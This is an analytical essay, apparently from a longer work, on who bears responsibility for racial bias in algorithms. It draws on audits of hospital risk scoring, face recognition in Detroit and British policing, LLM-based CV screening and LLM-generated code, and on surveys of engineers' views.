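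Medicine's record suggests that a profession can punish members who fall below its standards but is much worse at noticing when the standards themselves are unjust. For years, licensed doctors in the United States used a standard formula that adjusted estimates of kidney function by race. The formula could make Black patients appear healthier than they were and delay their placement on transplant lists. A national task force did not recommend replacing it until 2021. Doctors who used it were following accepted practice, which is what a licensing board usually expects.

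The most serious objection to licensing is that it would put too much of the burden on employees. Sharma calls engineers the people with the actual power to shape AI, yet she also describes companies that order them to cut corners. If Maya's company could still choose the goal, the deadline and the customer, a licence might mainly give it someone to blame after a scandal. Sharma answers that licensing would move some of that power from companies to engineers. This would work only if the law also stopped the company from replacing Maya with an unlicensed engineer, and if other licensed engineers refused the job for the same reason she did.

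## What investigations of deployed systems show about who could have prevented the harm

A licence might help Maya refuse a bad order, but it would protect applicants only if engineers in her position can usually see a racial disparity and do something about it. Much of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers run cases through a working system and compare the results across racial groups. Lawsuits, official papers and press reports show some of what people knew at the time.

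### The choice of what to predict

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses receive extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program, which Himmelreich and Lim also discuss. They compared the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the scores the program had given them. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

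The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same predicted cost.

An engineer who compared the program's accuracy by race in the most obvious way would have found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. To find the bias, she would have had to ask whether cost was a fair substitute for illness, which is partly a medical question. But checking this does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that picked out the less biased prediction target in a similar dataset using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Engineers did not have that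 method in 2019, and it works only for someone who has thought of an alternative target and knows the patients' race.

The developer was able to correct most of the error once it knew about it. After the researchers contacted it, the developer repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers also trained their own models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the models predicted total cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

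These results make it hard to blame the disparity on society alone. Unequal access to care produced the unequal costs, but somebody at the developer chose to predict costs, and a different choice would have removed most of the gap. The hospital could also have found the problem in its own records. What any individual engineer did wrong is much less clear. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a measure based on cost, that compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. All three suggestions are plausible, but they are guesses, because nobody interviewed the people involved.

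### Tests that nobody ran

Some disparities are easy to find once someone counts errors by group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The researchers collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted them by skin tone. Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. None of the three programs misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

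The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
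| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released improved versions within about seven months. Existing technology evidently allowed much smaller gaps, and the companies could have achieved them earlier if they had looked. Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit, which had been public for half a year, but their error rates were close to those it had found. This suggests that companies respond more to being named than to general knowledge of a problem, although five companies are too few to prove it. The first three companies may also have tuned their programs to this particular set of faces. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to an identity. It also said the researchers had used an outdated version.

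An engineer at Amazon in August 2018 had less excuse than one at IBM two years earlier, because a published test was available by then. It is unknown whether anyone at either company had asked to run a test. The error rates are now out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that predicted people's sex.

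Google had a public failure of the same kind in June 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. This was a gross representational harm. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied on Twitter within hours, called the result unacceptable and asked for permission to examine Alciné's photographs. Google soon removed the label. Zunger also mentioned that the program had previously tagged people of all races as dogs. Some people at Google therefore already knew it could mistake humans for animals, and someone could have considered what that mistake would mean for a Black user.

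Google's quick repair, removing the label, stayed in place for years. Wired reported in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) that the program still did not label gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and the New York Times found much the same in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023). Removing a label prevents the insult without making the program better at recognising Black people. It may still have been the right decision for a company that could not be sure the error would never recur, since few people need to search their photos for gorillas.

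Google later admitted in a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), a book by its engineers, that a product had been "inadequately designed and executed, failing to properly consider all racial groups". The chapter attributes such failures partly to a workforce that was mostly male and mostly white or Asian, and says that companies tend to choose speed when it conflicts with other goals. It also says that engineers are personally accountable and should know when not to build something, but it doesn't name anyone who skipped a test or approved a release.

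The same chapter describes a more encouraging case at Google, where recruiters asked for a feature that would show hiring managers an employee's low performance ratings as soon as the employee applied to move to another team. One engineer questioned whether past ratings predicted future performance. A review found that people with poor ratings who changed teams were just as likely to do well afterwards as people who had never had a poor rating, and Google concluded that managers should not use ratings in this way. The case was not specifically about race, and a company can be expected to publish its successes. Still, the engineer, much like Maya, had a customer's request and a doubtful measure of who would do well. Asking the question worked because the employer was willing to spend project time answering it.

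### What the police did with a match

A facial recognition program can also cause harm when officers treat its suggestions as evidence. In October 2018, someone stole about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in Detroit. According to Kashmir Hill's New York Times report *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), the Michigan State Police searched a database of photographs for a match to a still from the security video. The search returned the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who had nothing to do with the theft. Detroit police put his picture in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked him. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

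The state police had sent the match to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. The detectives could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. Instead, they asked someone to compare a blurred image with the face the software had already picked for resembling it, which was hardly an independent check. The police also knew how unreliable the software was. A few months after the arrest, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that, used alone, it would identify the wrong person about 96% of the time.

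The supplier, DataWorks Plus, sold the state police a system containing face-matching algorithms from two other companies. Its general manager told Hill that DataWorks did no formal testing for accuracy or bias. In December 2019, after the search but before the arrest, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Nobody can tell from a single case whether Williams's race caused the match, because the picture was poor and the software might have failed on a white man too.

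Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit settled, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or put someone in a line-up without other evidence linking them to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases back to 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

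All of these duties fall on the deployer, which is reasonable given how many chances it had to avoid the arrest. But DataWorks was not a party to the lawsuit, so the settlement does not show that the company or its engineers had done enough. They might, for example, have made the software reject pictures too dark or blurred to search. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is accurate. On that view, the city's mistake was to use the system at all, and better engineering would not have corrected that mistake.

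### The matching threshold in Britain

The British case is unusually informative because records show who learned of the disparity and when. British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software comes from the company Cognitec, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, bought it for police forces. The software scores each custody photograph for similarity to the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold finds the right person more often but also returns more photographs of the wrong people.

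The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras, and about 180,000 real custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The table gives the share of searches that found the volunteer when the photograph was present, and the share that returned a wrong person when it was absent.

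| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | Wrong person returned, white | Wrong person returned, Asian | Wrong person returned, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The figures by race don't show the large difference between Black women and Black men. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 9.9% of searches for Black women, but only 0.4% of searches for Black men and 0.1% of searches for white women. At the strictest threshold, 0.90, it returned no wrong people, but it found the right person in only 86.9% of searches for Black people, compared with 91.3% for white people and 97.9% for Asian people.

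A wrong result directly harms someone whose custody photograph looks similar to the searched picture, not the unknown person in that picture. The person wrongly matched may become a suspect in a stranger's crime.

People in government and the police had known about the problem for well over a year when the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, and ministers learned of the bias that October. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

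Police chiefs received the new findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. The council reversed its order the following month. Whoever chose the original setting, the police chiefs knowingly went back to a setting with a larger racial gap because it gave them more leads.

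The police had reason to care about leads, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. How many useful leads they lost is uncertain. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, but those pictures were mostly clear. A correct match from a poor camera image would probably score lower, so the strict setting may have discarded many correct matches along with the wrong ones. The police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches, which would have been a better basis for the decision than complaints.

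The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, which suggests that the police use one of them. Those are also the thresholds with a substantial racial gap.

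The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator examines the suggested faces, an investigating officer checks them again, and both need other evidence before acting. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they have questioned after a false match. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four police and crime commissioners, the elected officials and deputies who oversee forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". Their concern is reasonable, because officers in Detroit also reviewed a match before arresting Williams.

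An official inspection a year later weakened the defence further. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and had not always kept records of their searches. Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Under the strict threshold, 14% of searches did, so that threshold had probably not been restored.

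The police also decide whose pictures to search, which can matter more than the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be the top match, at a threshold of 0.70, when the person in the picture was not in the database. If the searched pictures were evenly divided by race and sex, 37% of these wrong suspects would be Black women. If the pictures matched the mix of people whom police arrest, only 9% would be. In that second case, though, Black and Asian people together would make up 56% of the wrong suspects, although they were about 17% of those arrested. The real figure is probably lower, because the test database had equal numbers of each group and the real one presumably holds mostly white faces. Forces also differ in how often they search. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports 31,078 searches of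 the national database by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 3,813 by Police Scotland, a far bigger difference than population alone would explain.

People who might have objected did not have the facts. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said her office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Even if the police chiefs' choice of threshold was defensible, they and the Home Office committed a separate failure by keeping it from the bodies that were supposed to judge it.

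In a December answer, Jones (2025), in *Police*, described the Home Office as the system's provider and police forces as its users, who had to make sure they met their legal duty on equality. That description leaves out Cognitec, the company that wrote the software. Its engineers may have measured the gap and told the Home Office, measured it and kept quiet, or never looked. Testing the finished product could not show which. The American findings of 2019 gave any supplier of face matching good reason to test for such a gap and any buyer good reason to ask for the results.

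Better engineering would have helped. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and its *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the new algorithm is highly accurate at settings with no significant difference between groups. Police using it would no longer have to choose between getting leads and reducing the racial gap, at least on pictures like those in the test. Wilding and Boffey reported that it was due to go into use in 2026. For a newer system that scans crowds, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it considered. A test on a few hundred volunteers can miss a small gap, so "no significant difference" does not mean that none exists.

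Large gaps remain elsewhere, even among the best products. CaraComp cites research finding that the best-performing algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both rates could be very small, though someone searching millions of faces would still notice the false matches.

Deployers can also stop using a system, as Essex Police did when it paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In November 2026, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

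### Language models that screen applicants

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to score job applications, so the company that builds a hiring tool may not have trained the model that does the scoring. Researchers test such models by giving them the same CV under different names, some more common among Black Americans and others among white Americans. Any consistent difference in the scores must then come from the name.

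An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models tended to score women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower than other comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

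A gap of 3 percentage points matters more when the employer is more selective. If a firm selects 20% of white applicants and 17% of Black applicants, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it selects 5% and 2%, the ratio is 0.4, which fails.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) got the opposite result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but did not reliably work here. Neutralising the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex worked better,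 usually bringing the difference below 1% and always below 2.5%.

The two audits used different prompts and mostly different models, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they give good reason not to assume that a language model will be biased in any particular direction, or that testing the model on its own will predict how it behaves in a finished product. Companies have since released newer models, which would need their own tests because these percentages may not hold for them.

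If Maya built her tool on such a model, the customer could change its racial effects by rewriting the job description, without touching her code. But she could no longer excuse a failure to test by saying she has no records of applicants' race, because she could test with invented names. She could repeat the test with each customer's own wording in a few hours. To neutralise patterns inside the model, she would usually need access that only its maker has, unless she used a model whose inner workings can be downloaded.

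Changing names, however, cannot reveal whether a model marks down long commutes or gaps in employment, because those details stay the same. A tool could pass the test perfectly and still reject Black applicants more often, just as the hospital program produced a racial disparity without using race. Finding that kind of disparity requires data on real applicants, such as those suing the hiring-software company Workday.

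### What the engineer knew

Suppose an auditor finds that Maya's original tool wrongly rejects 55% of able Black applicants and 25% of able white ones. Those figures would be the same if she had never checked, if she had asked for the data and her company had refused, if she had warned her manager and he had shipped the tool anyway, or if she had found the gap and hidden it. She would be blameless in some of these cases and badly at fault in others. An auditor could show that removing the distance input would have closed the gap, but could not tell from that result whether Maya had permission to remove it.

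The evidence about what people knew came from elsewhere. Journalists obtained the documents on the British threshold, a lawsuit and news reports revealed what Detroit's police had done, and Zunger volunteered what Google had seen before. An investigator judging Maya would want her test results, her messages to her manager and the record of who approved the release. Companies rarely publish this information, and many probably never write it down.

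Investigators also tend to study systems that have already caused trouble or that outsiders can access. If an engineer notices a bad input and removes it, auditors have no disparity to find. We know about the engineer who questioned the performance ratings only because Google told the story, and nobody has counted how many others have done the same or how many tried and were overruled.

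## What experiments on engineers and on public blame show

Researchers can test how better data, a warning or a code of ethics affects behavior by assigning people to different conditions at random and comparing what they do. The history of a deployed system cannot show what its engineers would have done in other circumstances. Only a few experiments have tested engineers.

### Reading the code of ethics

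*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM Code, saw a short version of the Code and could open the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

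Seeing the Code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested only whether the ACM Code did more than a general appeal to ethics. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of professionals with the Code and 59% of those without it chose the same option. A real effect of 12 percentage points would matter in practice, but an experiment with about 50 people in each group could easily miss it. Participants also only said what they would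 do, which carried no risk for them, and none of the named topics was discrimination.

McNamara and colleagues adapted their design from Cleek and Leonard's 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when participants had a code of ethics, so the wider evidence is mixed.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the ACM result to argue that the law should regulate software developers. The result is compatible with their proposal but does not test it, because licensing works partly by making people afraid of losing their licence, and the participants did not face that risk. The result also does not excuse anyone who has agreed to follow the Code, since a promise can bind people even when it has little effect on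 their behaviour.

News stories may have more influence. None of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen case said they would write the software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

### Biased programmers or biased data

People commonly blame biased software on its programmers' prejudices or blind spots, or on biased training data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared these two explanations in an experiment on about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. All had to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details like those in a job application.

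| Group | Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the data's flaw |

The unrepresentative data had a realistic flaw called sample selection, meaning the people in it were not a fair sample of those the model would evaluate. Maya's records have the same flaw because they cover only applicants whom firms hired.

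Random assignment made the engineers in the first two groups alike on average, including in their prejudices, so any difference in bias between their models had to come from the data. Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased data caused most of the bias. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

The findings about engineers are less certain than those about data, because researchers can't randomly assign an engineer's sex or race. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The implicit-bias test concerned gender and careers, and the researchers audited the finished models by changing only each candidate's gender. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether Black engineers would notice racial bias sooner than their colleagues.

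People can still be responsible for bias that comes from the data. The engineers in the experiment had to use the flawed data the researchers gave them, but in a company somebody chooses the data, and the developer or deployer usually has the money and access to get better records. Since the bias came from the data, the main duty to act falls on the developer or deployer. An engineer in Maya's position should check who is missing from the records and ask for the missing data.

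Better data also led engineers to put in more effort and respond more to incentives, which accounted for about a third of its benefit. A manager who sees careless work on a poor dataset may therefore be partly to blame for the carelessness.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random scatter. If two people would both score 250, a model that predicts 220 and 280 is wrong about each but right on average, while one that predicts 235 for both is consistently too low. Gaps between groups come from consistent errors, which the reminder did little to reduce. The technical paper worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and the group given the paper wrote worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder. Employers may achieve very little by circulating a fairness guide without checking that engineers can apply it.

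### Outrage at people and at algorithms

Public anger affects which companies come under pressure to change. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people are less angry about discrimination when an algorithm is the immediate cause. In one study, about 800 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because an initial screening rated them low. Some read that a human resources specialist had done the screening, others that an algorithm had. Outrage at the specialist's actions averaged 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 61 for the algorithm's. Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the difference.

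All eight main studies concerned gender. Two supplementary studies, with 122 and 240 participants, concerned race, and both found less outrage at the algorithm. The difference was 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, in the smaller study and about half that in the larger one. People probably react this way to racial discrimination, but how strongly is uncertain.

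In another study, participants were angrier at a company that screened by algorithm than at one that did not, before they heard about any discrimination. After they heard about it, their anger at the two companies did not differ significantly.

In a study of legal liability, the researchers asked 225 participants, all men, whether a company was liable for intentional discrimination against women. Agreement averaged 67 out of 100 when a person had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had. The lower average for the algorithm may be reasonable, because participants had read that such a claim requires intentional prejudice. The researchers did not ask about disparate impact, which requires no intent.

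The study most relevant to engineers varied who had built the algorithm but kept the discrimination the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.8 when the software came from a company known for treating women badly, and 5.0 when it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. A supplier's reputation may be some evidence of its motives, but it is poor evidence of carelessness. If Maya skips a test, her employer's good treatment of its own staff does not help the applicants. None of the studies measured how much blame an individual programmer deserved, and Bigman and colleagues leave that question to future research.

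People who work with software may be less easily outraged than the public. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at a person and their outrage at an algorithm.

Bigman also worked on *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which found the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Blaming the algorithm may therefore not calm the public. Even if it did, that would show only whom people were angry with, not who was at fault.

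### Racial bias in code that AI models write

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an engineer may release decision rules that she didn't write. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, gave four older models 343 programming tasks, such as deciding who was suited to a job or qualified for a benefit. They ran each program on records that differed only in one personal characteristic. Changing the person's race changed the result in 4.3% of the programs from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 19.4% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5's programs were racially biased, they tended to favour Black people, while those from Google's codechat-bison tended to favour white people, so an engineer correcting for the bias could not assume that it always runs in one direction.

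A later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did better on race. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) counted a program as biased if changing a characteristic altered the result for more than about 10% of people. By that standard, none of GPT-4o's programs for predicting income were biased by race, and 7% of those for predicting reoffending were. For sex, the figures were 78% and 74%. The engineer's instructions also affected bias. On a credit-scoring task, 62% of programs were biased by sex when the prompt required the model to use every characteristic in the data, compared with 21% when the model could choose.

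These tests mostly used simple rules, whereas many hiring tools learn from data. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) found that AI models included a sensitive characteristic, such as race, in 58.7% of the simple rules and 88.3% of the machine learning systems they wrote. These figures combine race with other characteristics. Including race as an input makes it possible for a system to treat racial groups differently, but does not prove that it does.

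Asking a model to be fair can make its code more biased. When Rabbi and colleagues told the models to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of racially biased programs rose from 19.4% to 25.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 10.4% to 21.5% for codechat-bison. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found that reasoning before writing code reduced the share of biased programs in nine other models from 64% to 40%, on average across race and other characteristics. Their prompts did not mention fairness. In one case, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and then produced code that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

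None of these studies tested the strongest models now in use, so their percentages may be out of date. All four looked only for code that uses race or another sensitive characteristic directly. Like the tests that change the name on a CV, they would miss a program that marked applicants down for living far away.

### A duty to use what works

Rabbi and colleagues also built a checking system from several AI agents. One agent lists the facts that a task requires, and others find and rewrite code that relies on anything else. The system reduced bias by 65% and made the programs more accurate. It might have flagged Maya's use of distance, unless her specification called for it. By contrast, telling every agent in a simulated development team to be fair produced more bias than giving no such instruction. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that no agent may have done the job because it was assigned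 to all of them.

If a check works, costs little and is available, an engineer needs a good reason not to use it, and an employer who could require it needs a good reason not to. This duty concerns what they do from now on. Whether to blame an engineer for not having used the check also depends on whether she had heard of it or should have, whether it existed when she released the software, and whether she had the time and permission to run it. Nobody could blame an engineer in 2025 for failing to use a system that Rabbi and colleagues published in 2026. It would also be harsh to blame someone who misunderstood a technical guide if her employer had given her no training.

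An average result also doesn't show whether a check would have helped in a particular case. Suppose a check corrects 65 of every 100 biased programs. If Maya skipped it, her program may have been one of the other 35, and then the check would have made no difference to the applicants. She could still be at fault for taking the risk.

### Code that an engineer has only reviewed

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who approves AI-written code without reading it closely. The program divides by zero and crashes, so a student cannot enrol. Camargo distinguishes who wrote the faulty expression from who is responsible for the failure.

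Many developers say that whoever submits the code is responsible for it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit and Hacker News, found wide support for the view that "It's not AI's code, it's my code". *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who judges every line as if he had written it himself, and another developer who admits to not reading most of the code.

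Developers may be unable to read all the code that AI agents write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Companies can use other AI tools to check the code, but *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) warns that this can make it unclear who has the authority to judge the code, while the human developers remain formally accountable. An employer that demands more code than its staff can check is to blame for much of what they miss.

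How much authorship matters depends on the fault. Suppose an AI model writes a line that deducts five points from every Black applicant. If Maya had typed that line herself, she could hardly claim she didn't know what it did. If she approved it without noticing, she was careless, perhaps badly so, but she did not intend to discriminate. For the distance input, authorship makes almost no difference, because an engineer can type that herself without realising its effect on Black applicants.

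In both cases, Maya can find the problem by running the tool on a set of applications and comparing the results by race. This takes no longer for a program ten times as long, so the amount of code is a poor excuse for skipping the test. She therefore owes it to the applicants whether she wrote the code or only approved it. Of the surveyed developers, 63% checked code against the requirements, but that would not help Maya, because her requirements never mentioned race. Only 38% relied on automated tests. Her employer could add the racial comparison to those tests so that it runs on every new version of the tool, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

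## What engineers and experts say about who is responsible

Running a racial comparison on every version of a tool would take little work, but few engineers seem to think of testing first. In the survey closest to the subject, de Souza Santos and colleagues asked 73 software professionals to choose the main way to keep racism out of algorithms. About 44% chose more diverse data, over 20% chose more diverse teams, and only about 7% chose better testing. More diverse data might not have helped Maya, because the tool could have learned to favor short commutes even from records that included plenty of Black workers.

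### A survey of 73 software professionals

Over 82% of the respondents agreed, at least partly, that an algorithm can produce racism, but someone could agree with that and still think that such racism is rare or that the customer is to blame for it. The questionnaire had no question about who is responsible, though a few respondents volunteered a view. One wrote that what algorithms do will "fully reflect the action of those who build them", and another wrote that companies with racially biased algorithms should have to answer for them.

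All 19 designers and all 10 managers agreed that algorithms can produce racism, but 7 of the 30 programmers disagreed or were undecided. When asked for examples, 41 people gave one, and 20 of these concerned image recognition. Hardly anyone mentioned decisions about housing, banking or health care, although one person said that job platforms can put some groups at a disadvantage. An engineer may therefore know that cameras misread Black faces but never consider that a system using the distance between an applicant's home and a warehouse could also produce racism.

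The percentages are weak evidence about engineers in general. De Souza Santos and colleagues invited people from their own professional network, sent the questionnaire to a large South American software company that had taken part in their earlier studies, and asked participants to pass it on. This is a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. People who choose to answer questions about racism may also be more concerned about it than those who don't. Of the 73 respondents, 48 were white, 18 were mixed-race, 6 were Black, and one gave no answer. If one Black respondent had answered differently, the result for that group would have moved by 17 percentage points.

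The researchers nevertheless concluded that diverse teams help produce algorithms that are less likely to discriminate. Their reason was that most respondents from under-represented groups recognised the problem. But most white respondents did too. Sixty people agreed with the statement, and only 25 respondents were not white or did not give their ethnicity, so at least 35 of the 48 white respondents must have agreed. More importantly, the survey measured only opinions. The researchers did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones or test the software that either had built.

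Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners from more than 100 companies, deliberately recruiting women, people of colour and people from the Global South. Members of marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than others and felt more able to act on them. They may notice more problems, or they may work on software that has more of them, since the respondents had different employers. The two largest groups were 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from race, sex or country.

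Diverse teams may still notice more, and the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues included too few Black engineers to settle the question. Either way, an employer that relies on its few Black engineers to catch racial harm is leaving them with a responsibility the whole team should share.

### Where engineers place responsibility

Much of the research on engineers' views of responsibility dates from 2018 to 2023, and attitudes may have changed since. In its 2018 survey of programmers, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow asked who is ultimately most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical. About 58% said upper management, 23% said the person who had the idea, and 20% said the programmer who wrote it. Yet about 80% said programmers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code.

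These answers are consistent if respondents took the obligation to be a forward-looking duty and "ultimately most responsible" to mean most to blame. Respondents also had to pick one party, so they could not answer that a manager and an engineer were both fully to blame.

Programmers also have an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Their opinions are good evidence of how they understand responsibility, and sometimes of how they avoid it, but they don't establish who is responsible. Even if every programmer blamed management, one who hid a bad test result would still be at fault, and an engineer who blames herself for everything may be wrong too.

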